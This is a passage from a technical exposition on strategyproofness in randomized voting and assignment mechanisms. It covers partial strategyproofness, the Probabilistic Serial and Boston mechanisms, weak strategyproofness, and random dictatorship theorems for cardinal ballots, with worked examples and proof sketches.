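Mennle and Seuken introduce the condition with the *Probabilistic Serial* mechanism, which Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin proposed in 2001. Everyone "eats" probability at the same speed, starting with their favourite object. When an object runs out, those eating it move on to their favourite remaining object, and everyone stops when their shares add up to 1.

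Suppose there is one copy each of a, b and c. Person 1 ranks them a, b, c; person 2 ranks them b, a, c; and person 3 ranks them b, c, a. If all three are honest, persons 2 and 3 finish eating b at time 1/2. Person 2 then joins person 1 in eating a, which runs out at time 3/4, and all three finish c together. If person 1 instead reports b, a, c, all three eat b until time 1/3, and then persons 1 and 2 share a until time 5/6.

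| Person 1's chance of getting | Honest report | Misreport |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| b | 0 | 1/3 |
| c | 1/4 | 1/6 |

With c worth 0, honesty is best if 3/4 × u(a) ≥ 1/2 × u(a) + 1/3 × u(b), which simplifies to

3/4 × u(a) ≥ u(b).

No other situation with three people and three single objects requires a lower ratio, so the degree of strategyproofness is exactly 3/4. With four people and four objects, it is 1/2. The degree rises as the number of people and the number of copies of each object grow together, and Daniel Abächerli proved in a master's thesis that it approaches 1.

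### Three axioms

Mennle and Seuken's measure also has a basis in axioms about what happens when a person swaps two neighbours in their ranking, moving b above a:

- *Swap monotonicity*: either the person's lottery stays the same, or their chance of b rises.
- *Upper invariance*: their chances of the objects they rank above both a and b stay the same.
- *Lower invariance*: their chances of the objects they rank below both stay the same.

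A mechanism is strategyproof for every utility function exactly when it satisfies all three conditions. This is close to what Gibbard proved for voting. His localized condition amounts to upper and lower invariance, and his nonperverse condition ensures that any remaining change favours the alternative that moved up. *An Axiomatic Decomposition of Strategyproofness for Ordinal Mechanism with Indifferences* (Mennle and Seuken, 2020) extends the result to any mechanism that turns rankings into lotteries, including rankings with ties. One of its examples is the International Olympic Committee's choice of a host city.

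Mennle and Seuken prove that a mechanism is r-partially strategyproof for some r above 0 if and only if it satisfies swap monotonicity and upper invariance. Lower invariance, the other half of Gibbard's condition, is not required. In the Probabilistic Serial example, person 1's swap breaks only lower invariance, by reducing the chance of c from 1/4 to 1/6. The swap in Lederer's three-voter example also breaks only lower invariance.

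These two axioms are enough because any misreport that changes a person's lottery must lower their chance of a, the highest-ranked object whose chance changes. This can be shown by breaking the misreport into swaps. There are only finitely many profiles, so there is a smallest amount δ by which any chance can change, and the person loses at least δ of their chance of a. At best, the misreport gives them b, the object just below a, for certain, when they would have received a with probability δ and otherwise their last choice by reporting honestly. The gain is then u(b) − δ × u(a), which is not positive for anyone who qualifies for r = δ.

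This value of r is often too cautious. Under RD^10 with 100 voters, δ is 1/100, but the exact degree is 1/11, as we will see below. To find the exact degree, one can use a discounted version of stochastic dominance. For every honest lottery p, every misreport's lottery q and every rank K, r must satisfy

Σ r^j × p(x_j) ≥ Σ r^j × q(x_j),

where j runs from 1 to K. For the Probabilistic Serial example and K = 2, this gives 3/4 × r ≥ 1/2 × r + 1/3 × r², so r is again at most 3/4.

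Checking only misreports that swap two neighbouring objects in an agent's ranking is enough to establish full strategyproofness, but it gives a weaker guarantee for partial strategyproofness. *Local Sufficiency for Partial Strategyproofness* (Mennle and Seuken, 2015) shows that if no such swap benefits any agent whose utilities satisfy the bound r, then no misreport benefits any agent whose utilities satisfy the bound r². With four or more objects, no smaller exponent works in general. For example, passing the swap test at r = 1/2 guarantees partial strategyproofness only at r = 1/4.

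### The two ends of the scale

Every utility function without ties satisfies the bound for some r below 1, so a mechanism that is r-partially strategyproof for every r below 1 is fully strategyproof.

As r approaches 0, the only people left are those who care overwhelmingly more about each choice than about everything below it. In the limit, they compare lotteries *lexicographically*, which means they look first at the chance of their favourite, consider the chance of their second choice only if the first is equal, and so on. Such a person would rather have a 1% chance of their first choice and a 99% chance of their third than their second choice for certain. For a fixed number of people and objects, a mechanism has a positive degree of strategyproofness if and only if honesty is best for everyone who compares lotteries lexicographically.

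Mennle and Seuken show that, with three or more objects and r strictly between 0 and 1, no looser condition than the ratio condition can ensure that people who satisfy it never gain by misreporting under any r-partially strategyproof mechanism. For any utility function that fails the condition, they construct an r-partially strategyproof mechanism under which a person with that function gains by misreporting.

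Their construction also works for voting. For three alternatives and r = 1/2, the rule draws one voter at random and checks whether that voter ranks a above b. If so, each alternative wins with probability 1/3. Otherwise, b wins with probability 2/3, and the remaining 1/3 is split equally between a and c if the voter ranks c last, or goes entirely to c if the voter ranks a last. When a voter with the ranking a, b, c swaps a and b, a's probability falls by 1/6 and b's rises by 1/3, which benefits the voter exactly when b is worth more than half as much as a. This rule is anonymous but not neutral, since it singles out a and b. The result therefore leaves open whether all neutral rules with the same degree protect a larger set of voters.

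### How much the other voters can gain

From the degree of strategyproofness we can tell who cannot gain by misreporting, but not how much anyone else can gain. *Approximate strategyproofness* limits that gain. A mechanism is ε-approximately strategyproof if no misreport raises anyone's expected utility by more than ε, with all utilities between 0 and 1. The definition needs this scale because otherwise multiplying a person's utilities by a large number would multiply any gain as well.

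*The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (Mennle and Seuken, 2015) proves that this holds if and only if, for every j, no misreport raises anyone's chance of getting one of their top j choices by more than ε. If the best choice is worth 1 and the worst 0, the gaps in the gap formula add up to 1, so the gain from a misreport is a weighted average of the increases in these chances. The gain therefore cannot exceed the largest increase, and it comes close when nearly all the weight is on that increase.

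A high degree of strategyproofness also limits the gain from misreporting. Mennle and Seuken show that, under an r-partially strategyproof mechanism with m objects, this gain is at most the sum of 1 − r^j for j from 1 to m. With three objects and r = 0.99, the bound is about 0.06. At r = 1/2 it is above 1, so it gives no information.

### Two versions of the Boston mechanism

Many school districts assign places with the *Boston mechanism*. Students apply to their first choice, and each school accepts applicants in order of priority until it is full. Rejected students apply to their second choice in the next round, even if that school is already full, and so on. Under the *adaptive* Boston mechanism, which is more common in Europe, rejected students apply instead to their favourite school that still has places.

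Suppose there are four schools with one place each, and a lottery decides priority. Student 1 ranks them a, c, b, d. Students 2 and 3 rank a first and b second, and student 4 ranks c first. Under the classic mechanism, student 1 gets a with probability 1/3. Otherwise, student 1 applies in the second round to c, which student 4 has already taken, while another student takes b, so student 1 ends up at d. By ranking b above c, student 1 would still get a with probability 1/3 but would also get b with probability 1/3, which is better under every utility function that fits the true ranking. Under the adaptive mechanism, an honest report already gives student 1 these chances.

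The swap violates swap monotonicity under the classic mechanism, because if student 1 moves c back above b, their chance of b falls but their chance of c stays at zero. Mennle and Seuken prove that the adaptive mechanism has a positive degree of strategyproofness if every common order of priority is possible. The classic mechanism has degree 0 if there are at least four students, at least four schools, and exactly as many places as students. An earlier method of comparing mechanisms by how easy they are to manipulate did not distinguish between the two. In the small cases they could compute, the adaptive mechanism's degree is 1/2 with three schools and 1/3 with four, and it does not rise with the number of students.

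Plurality voting with ties broken at random fails in the same way, because a voter whose favourite has no chance of winning loses nothing by voting for someone else. Mixing in some RD solves this problem, because voting for someone else then always lowers the favourite's chance. With five voters and three alternatives, an equal mixture of the two has degree 2/7.

Such mixing does not always work. *Hybrid Mechanisms* (Mennle and Seuken, 2013) studies mixtures with random serial dictatorship, in which people choose objects one after another in a random order. Mixing in even a small share of the classic Boston mechanism can reduce the degree from 1 to 0. But the adaptive mechanism can be mixed in gradually, because any swap that changes someone's chances under it also changes them under random serial dictatorship.

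### The degree of Lederer's rules

We can calculate each voting rule's degree by combining Lederer's conditions with Mennle and Seuken's definition, although neither paper gives these values. If the last choice is worth 0, RD^k is safe exactly for voters whose second choice is worth at most 1/(k + 1) times as much as their favourite, so its degree is 1/(k + 1).

For OMNI*, the condition becomes

u(1) + u(3) + … + u(m−1) ≥ (m − 1) × u(2).

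This holds for every voter whose utilities satisfy the bound with r = 1/(m − 1). For any larger r, it fails for some voter whose third and lower choices have utility close to zero. When there are at least as many voters as alternatives, the degree of strategyproofness is therefore exactly 1/(m − 1).

COND has no positive degree of strategyproofness. In the earlier example, a voter creates a cycle by swapping their second and third choices. This raises their favourite's chance of winning, which violates upper invariance. With three alternatives, for every r above 0, some voters whose utilities satisfy the bound for that r gain from this swap.

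For three alternatives and 100 voters, the two measures compare as follows. The gains also come from applying Mennle and Seuken's test to each rule:

| Rule | Degree of strategyproofness | Upper limit on the gain from a misreport |
|---|---|---|
| RD | 1 | 0 |
| RD^1 | 1/2 | 0.01 |
| RD^10 | 1/11 | 0.10 |
| OMNI* | 1/2 | 0.33 |
| COND | none | 0.33 |

RD^10 protects far fewer voters than OMNI*, but the voters it does not protect have less to gain by misreporting. Completing a landslide under RD^10 removes only the 10% chance that one of the ten dissenters decides, whereas completing a majority under OMNI* can remove a one-in-three chance that the voter's last choice wins. So which rule is safer depends on whether voters misreport for any gain or only for a large one.

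If we apply Lederer's theorem on rank-based rules to utilities that are almost zero from third place down, we find that no k-unanimous rank-based rule can have a degree above 1/(k + 1) or 1/(m − 1), whichever is larger. RD^k reaches this limit when k is at most m − 2, and OMNI* reaches it when k is larger. The cases that Lederer left open for these rules therefore do not affect the best possible degree.

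### What a single ratio hides

With three alternatives, RD^k and OMNI* are safe for exactly the voters who qualify for their degrees, but with more alternatives they are also safe for some voters who don't. For example, a voter with utilities 9, 3, 2, 1 and 0 qualifies only if r is at least 2/3, because the third choice has two thirds of the utility of the second. Yet this voter cannot gain by misreporting under RD^2, whose degree is 1/3, or under OMNI*, whose degree is 1/4. In a similar example from Mennle and Seuken, with four students and four schools, the adaptive Boston mechanism has degree 1/3, but a student with utilities 6, 2, 1 and 0 has no reason to misreport.

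Under OMNI*, a voter who likes their third choice almost as much as their second has less to fear from an even draw, and so less reason to misreport. Yet the ratio condition is harder for this voter to meet, because the closer the two utilities are, the larger r must be.

The degree can also misrank two rules for particular voters. With five alternatives, RD^2 has a higher degree than OMNI*, but a voter with utilities of 25, 10, 9, 8 and 0 cannot gain by misreporting under OMNI* and can under RD^2. This is because RD^2 is strategyproof only for voters who value their favourite at least three times as much as their second choice.

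The measure misses the most when a rule is safe only for voters whose utility for their second choice lies in a middle range. If the favourite is worth 1 and the last choice 0, Lederer's computer-found rule f² is safe for voters who value their second choice between 1/3 and 2/3, and COND with three alternatives is safe only for those who value it at exactly 1/2. Neither rule has a positive degree, because every set of voters that the ratio condition allows includes some who care almost only about their favourite. A planner who used the degree alone would reject f² even if every voter had utilities 3, 2 and 0, although f² is safe for those voters and RD^1 would give them a reason to misreport.

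### What carries over from assignment to voting

The axioms, the two limits and the link to approximate strategyproofness concern only how one person's report changes the lottery they face, so they also hold for voting rules. The results on the Probabilistic Serial and Boston mechanisms apply only to assignment.

The case for giving up lower invariance rather than another axiom also rests partly on results about assignment. Mennle and Seuken point out that the Probabilistic Serial mechanism violates only this axiom and is *ordinally efficient*, meaning that no other assignment would give some people a stochastically dominant lottery without making anyone else's worse. They cite impossibility results showing that mechanisms that keep lower invariance but drop one of the other axioms cannot combine this efficiency with certain fairness conditions. In voting, RD^k and OMNI* also violate only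 lower invariance, but COND and f² violate upper invariance.

As the number of copies of each object grows, truthful reporting under the Probabilistic Serial mechanism becomes safe for almost everyone. Adding voters doesn't have this effect on OMNI*, whose degree of partial strategyproofness stays at 1/(m − 1). If RD^k must always elect an alternative that 90% of voters rank first, its degree falls from 1/11 with 100 voters to 1/101 with 1,000, while the limit on the gain from a misreport stays at 0.10.

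## Counting a misreport only if it pays for every utility function

Under plurality voting, a voter whose favourite has no chance can gain by voting for someone else, however large or small the gaps between their utilities. Brandt and Lederer study *weakly strategyproof* rules, under which no misreport raises a voter's expected utility for every utility function that fits the voter's true ranking. Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler considered this condition in 1986, and Bogomolnaia and Moulin later popularised it for assignment problems.

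In the gap formula, a misreport now counts only if every Q_j is at least as large as P_j and at least one is larger. If it lowers the voter's chance of getting their favourite even slightly, it does not count, although most voters with that ranking might gain from it.

| Condition | A misreport counts if it pays for | What a designer can promise a voter |
|---|---|---|
| SD-strategyproofness | at least one fitting utility function | You can never gain by misreporting |
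| U-strategyproofness | at least one fitting utility function in U | You can never gain by misreporting if your utility function is in U |
| Weak strategyproofness | every fitting utility function | Nobody who knows only your ranking can be certain that a misreport would benefit you |

The last guarantee matters most to voters who follow the advice of a party or newspaper, which may know how its supporters rank the candidates but not how strongly they feel. It matters much less to voters who know their own utilities, since they may still gain by misreporting.

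### From one utility function to the weak condition

If a rule is strategyproof for a single utility function u and its renamings, it is also weakly strategyproof. If it were not, some misreport would raise the voter's expected utility under every utility function that fits the voter's ranking. One of the renamings of u fits that ranking, so the misreport would raise expected utility under that renaming, which contradicts the assumption. RD^k, OMNI* and f² are therefore weakly strategyproof.

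The converse fails. One example, with four alternatives, is COND, which draws evenly among all alternatives if there is no Condorcet winner. It is weakly strategyproof for any number of alternatives, because the earlier proof for three carries over. An even draw is better than a certain winner for every utility function that fits the voter's ranking only if that winner is the voter's last choice, and it is worse for every such function only if the winner is the voter's favourite. As before, a misreport can't stop the last choice from being the Condorcet winner or make the favourite the Condorcet winner.

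But every voter can gain from at least one of two misreports at some profile. In a cycle, a voter can sometimes make their second choice the Condorcet winner, and they gain if that choice is worth more to them than the average of the four utilities. When the Condorcet winner is their third choice, a voter can sometimes create a cycle, and they gain if that choice is worth less than the average.

| Utilities | Average | Does settling for the second choice pay? | Does creating a cycle pay? |
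|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 3, 2, 0 | 3.75 | No | Yes |
| 10, 9, 8, 0 | 6.75 | Yes | No |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

If neither misreport benefited the voter, the second choice would be worth at most the average and the third choice at least the average. This is impossible because the voter prefers the second choice to the third.

COND can therefore be weakly strategyproof even though Lederer proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule for four or more alternatives is strategyproof for even one utility function and its renamings. Under the weak condition, we can choose a different utility function to rule out each misreport. The first row of the table rules out settling for the second choice, and the second row rules out creating a cycle. Lederer's condition requires a single utility function that makes both misreports unprofitable.

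### One utility function for each profile

Balbuzanov (2016), in *Convex strategyproofness with an application to the probabilistic serial mechanism*, proposes an intermediate condition. At each profile, a single utility function that fits the voter's ranking must make honesty at least as good as every misreport, but the function may differ between profiles. COND satisfies this condition. We can choose a utility function that values almost only the voter's favourite when there is no Condorcet winner, and one that mainly favours avoiding the voter's last choice when there is.

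Weak strategyproofness does not guarantee even this much. In an example from Balbuzanov, a person ranks a above b above c and can obtain three lotteries:

| Report | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| First misreport | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Second misreport | 0.41 | 0 | 0.59 |

Neither misreport helps the voter under every utility function that fits the ranking, because the first lowers the chance of a and the second lowers the chance of getting a or b. But if a has utility 1 and c has utility 0, the first helps whenever b's utility is above 0.025, and the second helps whenever it is below about 0.37. Every voter with this ranking therefore gains from at least one of them.

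A voting rule can offer exactly these choices. Suppose only one voter's ballot counts. The rule uses the first lottery if the ballot ranks a over b over c, the second if it puts b first, and the third otherwise. This rule is weakly strategyproof, yet a voter who ranks a over b over c should always misreport.

Balbuzanov proves that the intermediate condition holds exactly when no one can gain by choosing a report at random. In the example, tossing a coin to choose between the two misreports gives a and b probability 0.35 each and c probability 0.30, which is better than reporting truthfully for every utility function that fits the true ranking. The Probabilistic Serial mechanism never allows such a gain.

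### Turning scores into probabilities

Brandt and Lederer give a general recipe for weakly strategyproof rules when ballots contain no ties. Each alternative receives a score that is zero or more, and its probability is its share of the total score. The scores must meet three conditions whenever a voter swaps two neighbouring alternatives on a ballot:

- The scores of all other alternatives stay the same.
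- The score of the alternative that moves up does not fall.
- If the score of the alternative that moves up stays the same, so does the score of the one that moves down.

At most one alternative at a time may also have an infinite score, and that alternative is certain to win. The third condition has some exceptions in that case.

Gibbard's two conditions for SD-strategyproofness apply to the probabilities, whereas the first two conditions here apply only to the scores. A swap can therefore change the total score, and so change the probabilities of alternatives that did not move. Every SD-strategyproof rule fits the recipe if its probabilities are used as the scores.

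To see why the recipe works, suppose all scores are positive and finite, and compare the total score after a misreport with the total after an honest ballot.

1. If the total rises, the voter's favourite has a smaller share, because a misreport cannot raise its score. A voter who cares almost only about their favourite would lose.
2. If the total falls, the voter's last choice has a larger share, because a misreport cannot lower its score. A voter who mainly wants to avoid their last choice would lose.
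3. If the total stays the same but some scores change, consider the highest-ranked alternative whose score changes. By the third condition, its score must fall. The voter is then less likely to get that alternative or a better one, so a voter with an overwhelming utility gap just below it would lose.

One family of such rules scores each alternative by the number of voters who rank it first, raised to a power k. With k = 1 the rule is random dictatorship (RD), and as k grows it approaches plurality voting. All these rules are ex post efficient, because an alternative that nobody ranks first has a score of zero.

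The earlier plurality example shows how little protection weak strategyproofness may give. Five voters have the favourites a, b, b, c and c, and the first ranks b second and c third. With k = 2, an honest ballot gives a probability 1/9 and b and c 4/9 each. If the first voter puts b first instead, b wins with probability 9/13 and c with 4/13. If a is worth 1 to this voter and c is worth 0, the voter gains from the misreport when b is worth more than 13/29, or about 0.45. With k = 10, the voter gives up only a 1 in 2,049 chance of a, and gains when b is worth more than about 0.001. The rule is still weakly strategyproof, but hardly any real voter in this position would be better off voting honestly.

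A second family uses the *Copeland score*, the number of pairwise votes an alternative wins, with a tie counting as half. With k = 1 this gives the pair draw, and higher powers favour alternatives that win more votes. Giving a Condorcet winner an infinite score makes the rule Condorcet-consistent. COND can also be defined by scores, with an infinite score for the Condorcet winner and a score of 1 for every other alternative.

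Some weakly strategyproof rules do not fit the recipe, such as the omninomination rule, which draws evenly among all alternatives that somebody ranks first. Brandt and Lederer therefore give an exact test for rules that depend only on first choices. Such a rule is weakly strategyproof if and only if every misreport that changes the lottery lowers the chance of the voter's favourite. If some misreport changed the lottery without lowering that chance, we could rank the alternatives below the favourite so that those with increased probability came first, because the rule ignores this part of the ballot. The misreport would then benefit the voter under every utility function consistent with that ranking.

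### Efficiency and Condorcet winners together

Brandt and Lederer found no weakly strategyproof rule that is both ex post efficient and Condorcet-consistent, but a weakly strategyproof, Condorcet-consistent rule can come very close to ex post efficiency. With four alternatives and an odd number of voters, one such rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise picks each alternative with probability proportional to the tenth power of its Copeland score. If all voters prefer some other alternative to x, this rule elects x with probability at most 1/2,050.

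They prove that two common kinds of rule cannot close this gap. An *even-chance rule* always draws evenly from some set of alternatives, which may contain only one. With at least five alternatives and an odd number of voters, at least five, no weakly strategyproof even-chance rule is both ex post efficient and Condorcet-consistent. The proof leads to two profiles that differ only in the ballot of voter 3, whose true ranking is e, d, c, a, b:

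| Voter 3 reports | Alternative excluded by efficiency | Even draw among |
|---|---|---|
| e, d, c, a, b | d, because everyone ranks e above it | a, b, c, e |
| d, a, e, b, c | c, because everyone ranks b above it | a, b, d, e |

By misreporting, voter 3 exchanges a one-in-four chance of c for the same chance of d. This raises the voter's expected utility under every utility function that fits their ranking.

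Suitable even-chance rules exist when there are at most four voters or at most four alternatives. With four voters, for instance, the rule can elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise draw evenly among the voters' favourites. For larger even numbers of voters, Brandt and Lederer prove the impossibility only with the added requirement that no alternative except a Condorcet winner is ever certain to be elected.

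A *pairwise rule* depends only on the margins of the pairwise votes, as most Condorcet-consistent rules do. With at least five alternatives, no neutral pairwise rule defined for electorates of every size is both weakly strategyproof and ex post efficient, whether or not it is Condorcet-consistent. Brandt and Lederer conjecture that no weakly strategyproof rule, pairwise or not, is both Condorcet-consistent and ex post efficient. They expect a proof to be very difficult, because weakly strategyproof rules can come arbitrarily close to having both properties.

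### When voters may report ties

Allowing ties on ballots makes it much easier to find misreports that benefit the voter under every utility function. Suppose voter 1 likes a and b equally and c less, while voters 2 and 3 report b, c, a and c, a, b. Then a and b tie, b beats c, and c beats a, so COND draws evenly among all three. If voter 1 falsely reports b, a, c, then b wins for certain. This raises the chance of getting one of voter 1's two favourites from 2/3 to 1, which raises voter 1's expected utility under every utility function consistent with their true preferences.

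No other Condorcet-consistent rule avoids this problem, as Brandt had shown in 2015. Brandt and Lederer discuss two further impossibilities for ballots with ties:

- With at least four voters and four alternatives, no anonymous and neutral rule is both weakly strategyproof and ordinally efficient, which for voting means that no other lottery stochastically dominates the chosen one for every voter.
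- With at least three voters and three alternatives, every weakly strategyproof and ex post efficient even-chance rule has one or two fixed voters whose favourites include every possible winner.

Brandl and colleagues first used a computer to prove the result on ordinal efficiency. Their proof took 14 pages and covered 47 profiles, so they checked it with proof-checking software. Brandt and Lederer replace it with a proof of under two pages that uses 13 profiles. When voters' preferences have no ties, RD has all the properties that this theorem shows to be incompatible when ties are allowed.

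Random serial dictatorship still works if ex post efficiency is enough. Under this rule, each voter in turn narrows the remaining alternatives to those they like best. The result on even-chance rules does not apply because random serial dictatorship can give alternatives unequal probabilities.

### Comparing lotteries without expected utility

Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, drop expected utility and use Hoang's comparison, under which a voter prefers the lottery that is more likely to give the better result. In symbols, the voter prefers p to q if

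Σ p(x)·q(y) > Σ q(x)·p(y),

where both sums run over all pairs in which the voter ranks x above y. Any two lotteries can be compared, but the preferences can be inconsistent. Suppose a voter ranks a, b, c, d. This voter is indifferent between b for certain and a coin toss between a and d, and also between that toss and one between b and c. Yet the voter strictly prefers b for certain to the toss between b and c.

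If a misreport benefits a voter under every fitting utility function, it also benefits them under this comparison. A rule that is strategyproof for voters who compare lotteries this way is therefore weakly strategyproof. Under such a rule, a misreport never makes a voter more likely to get a better outcome than a worse one, compared with reporting honestly. RD has this property, because every SD-strategyproof rule does.

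No Condorcet-consistent rule is strategyproof for these voters when there are at least four alternatives and an odd number of voters, at least five. COND fails because an even draw among four alternatives is twice as likely to be better than a voter's third choice as worse, so a voter whose third choice would otherwise win can gain by creating a cycle. With three alternatives, the draw is equally likely to be better or worse than the second choice, and COND is strategyproof for these voters if no pairwise vote ties. Brandt and colleagues extend COND to profiles with ties while preserving this property.

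Efficiency is also harder to achieve. Suppose three voters rank a, b, c, one ranks b, a, c and one ranks c, a, b. RD chooses a with probability 3/5 and b and c with probability 1/5 each. The first three voters would prefer a for certain, and the other two would be indifferent, since RD gives each of them an equal chance of something better and something worse than a. With at least four alternatives and three, five or at least seven voters, no anonymous and neutral rule can both avoid inefficient lotteries like this one and be strategyproof under this comparison.

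Maximal lotteries do avoid them, but they are not even weakly strategyproof. In Brandt's five-voter example, the maximal lottery selects a with probability 3/5 and b and c with probability 1/5 each. If one of the two voters who rank b, c, a reports c, a, b instead, c wins with probability 3/5 and a and b with probability 1/5 each. The misreport leaves the chance of b unchanged and moves probability 2/5 from the voter's last choice to their second, which raises their expected utility for every utility function consistent with their ranking.

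## When ballots report utilities

Under every rule so far, two voters with the same ranking cast the same ballot, even if one barely prefers their favourite to their second choice and the other cares only about their favourite winning. On a *cardinal ballot*, voters report the utilities themselves, and a *cardinal rule* assigns a lottery to every list of reported utility functions. Such a rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise their true expected utility by reporting a different utility function, whatever the others report. Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that, with three or more alternatives, a unanimous and strategyproof cardinal rule must still be a random dictatorship if voters may report any utility function.

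### Why voters exaggerate

The obvious use for cardinal ballots is to add up the utilities and elect the alternative with the largest sum. Suppose each voter gives their favourite 1 and their last choice 0, and three voters have these true utilities:

| Voter | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1 |

If everyone is honest, b wins. Voter 1 can report 0.1 for b instead of 0.7, which lowers b's sum to 1.1 and elects a. Voter 3 can get the same result by reporting 0.9 instead of 0.4 for a, their second choice.

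Making each alternative's probability proportional to its sum does not solve the problem. If ballots have no fixed scale, voter 1 can raise their expected utility from 0.65 to 0.83 by multiplying all three numbers by ten. Even with a fixed scale, voter 1 gains slightly by reporting 0.99 for b.

A deterministic strategyproof rule cannot use the sizes of the gaps between a voter's utilities. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) explain in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* that if two reports with the same ranking led to different winners, a voter with that ranking would submit the report that elects the winner they prefer, whatever their true utilities.

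With lotteries, a rule can reward honest reports of intensity. Ehlers and colleagues give an example for a single voter who is known to rank a, b, c. If the voter reports utility θ for b, on a scale from 0 to 1, the probabilities are:

- a: 1/2 − θ²/4
- b: θ/2
- c: 1/2 − θ/2 + θ²/4

Raising the reported value of b increases b's probability and lowers the probabilities of a and c. At a report of θ, a small increase in b's probability lowers a's probability by θ times as much, so the voter does best to raise the report until θ equals b's true value. A report that is off by 0.4 lowers the voter's expected utility by 0.04.

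A similar rule works for all rankings. It picks one voter at random and uses the lottery that voter likes best among those within a fixed distance of the even draw. At a distance of 0.2, utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 give probabilities of 0.475, 0.333 and 0.192, while utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 give 0.427, 0.402 and 0.171. The rule is anonymous, neutral and strategyproof, and it uses the voters' intensities. But it is far from unanimous, because at this distance an alternative that everybody ranks first wins less than half the time.

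### The theorems and a correction

Gibbard proved the random dictatorship theorem for ballots that contain only rankings. A proof is harder for cardinal ballots, because a change in one reported utility could alter every alternative's probability. When a voter swaps two neighbours in a ranking, strategyproofness allows only those two alternatives' probabilities to change.

Hylland never published the 1980 paper. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007) state the theorem in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*. If there are three or more alternatives and each voter has a single favourite, with ties allowed among the rest, a cardinal rule is strategyproof and unanimous if and only if it is a random dictatorship.

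Hylland also allowed voters to have several tied favourites, as did Shasikanta Nandeibam, who published another proof in 2013. Nandeibam assumed unanimity, while Hylland used a version of *citizens' sovereignty*, the idea that voters can bring about any outcome. Under either assumption, the rule must be a *weak random dictatorship*, which gives each voter a fixed weight and divides it among that voter's tied favourites. Random serial dictatorship is one example.

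This condition is necessary but not sufficient for strategyproofness. Suppose a rule draws voter 1, who is indifferent between a and b, and breaks the tie in favour of the one voter 2 reports liking less. The rule is a weak random dictatorship, but voter 2 has a reason to lie.

The 2007 proof contains a mistake, which John Hegeman pointed out. It considers two voters with different favourites, a and b, and shrinks each voter's utility gap between a and b towards zero. It then assumes that the order in which the two gaps shrink makes no difference. In a correction under the same title, Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) suggest three ways to repair the proof:

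- Allow ties for first place and require the rule to be continuous.
- Require that if all voters have the same top two alternatives, no other alternative can win.
- Require that an alternative which every voter puts last cannot win.

They carried out the repair for the third condition and could not show that any of the three conditions is unnecessary. The corrected proof therefore covers fewer rules than the 2007 theorem. Hylland's and Nandeibam's proofs still support the theorem. They use a different approach and first establish the result for voters with a single favourite.

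### Why unanimity leads back to random dictatorship

The argument is easiest to follow for two voters if we add the second condition, which every ex post efficient rule satisfies.

1. Suppose voter 1 ranks a first and b second, and voter 2 ranks b first and a second. Only a and b can win. Each voter wants as much probability as possible on their favourite, so the rule cannot let the sizes of their gaps affect the division. Alternative a wins with some fixed probability λ.
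2. Now let voter 2 rank b first and the rest in any order, while voter 1 values b at almost 1. Voter 1 could make b win for certain by putting it first, so the honest lottery must be worth almost 1 too. Other alternatives therefore have almost no chance, provided voter 1 values them clearly less than b. Voter 2 could also report a as second choice, as in step 1, and a voter who truly ranks a second could do the reverse. Neither can gain, so a still wins with probability close to λ.
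3. As in the two-voter proof for rankings, comparing different pairs of favourites shows that λ is the same for every pair.
4. Suppose voter 1 ranks a first, voter 2 ranks b first, and both value a compromise s at almost 1. Call the lottery p. Consider another possible voter 1, whose favourite is s and who likes everything except b almost as much. An honest ballot gives this voter about λ, and copying the first ballot gives about 1 − p(b). Honesty therefore requires p(b) to be at least about 1 − λ. The same argument for voter 2 shows that p(a) must be at least about λ. Nothing is left for s.
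5. Lowering the reported utility of s, with the others fixed, can never raise its probability. So s also has no chance when the voters like it less.

For larger groups, Dutta and colleagues merge two voters into one and use induction, as Sen did for rankings.

The theorem is most troubling when there is an obvious compromise. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters and 1,001 alternatives, where each voter has a different favourite and all of them rank the remaining alternative second. Random dictatorship never elects this compromise. Even if all 1,000 voters reported on cardinal ballots that the compromise is worth 0.99 to them, a unanimous strategyproof rule would still have to ignore this.

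### Rules that respond smoothly

Ehlers and colleagues replace unanimity with continuity, which limits how much the lottery can change when a voter slightly changes the reported utilities but keeps the same ranking. Voters in their model report non-negative utilities on any scale, so a ballot of 3, 1 and 0 is different from one of 30, 10 and 0.

With the other voters' ballots fixed, let V(u) be the expected utility of an honest voter with utility function u. Under a strategyproof rule, no other report gives the voter a better lottery, so V(u) is the highest expected utility that u gives to any available lottery. Each lottery's expected utility is linear in u, so V is convex, and the lottery the voter receives gives a slope of V at u. If we multiply all utilities by a positive α and add β, V changes to αV(u) + β and its slope stays the same. The voter must therefore receive the same lottery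 before and after this change wherever V has only one slope, which is almost everywhere.

The exceptions are points where a voter is indifferent between two lotteries. In one of Ehlers and colleagues' examples, a voter who ranks a, b, c gets them with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the utility gap between a and b is larger than the gap between b and c, and 0, 3/4 and 1/4 if it is smaller. If the gaps are equal, both lotteries are worth the same to the voter, so the rule's choice between them can depend on the scale of the reported utilities. For example, it can give the first lottery to a voter who reports 1, 0.5 and 0 and the second to one who reports 2, 1 and 0.

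Continuity removes these exceptions. The lottery can then depend on a voter's ranking and on the ratios between their utility gaps, but not on the scale of their utilities.

The last stage requires *uniform continuity*, which means that a small enough change in the reported utilities changes the lottery only slightly, and that the same threshold for "small enough" works for all ballots. If the utilities 3, 1, 0 and 3, 2, 0 are all divided by a million, the two ballots differ by only a millionth, so their lotteries must be almost identical. Rescaling does not change either lottery, so the original ballots must also lead to almost identical lotteries. We can divide by as large a number as we like, so the lotteries must be exactly the same, which means that the rule uses only rankings.

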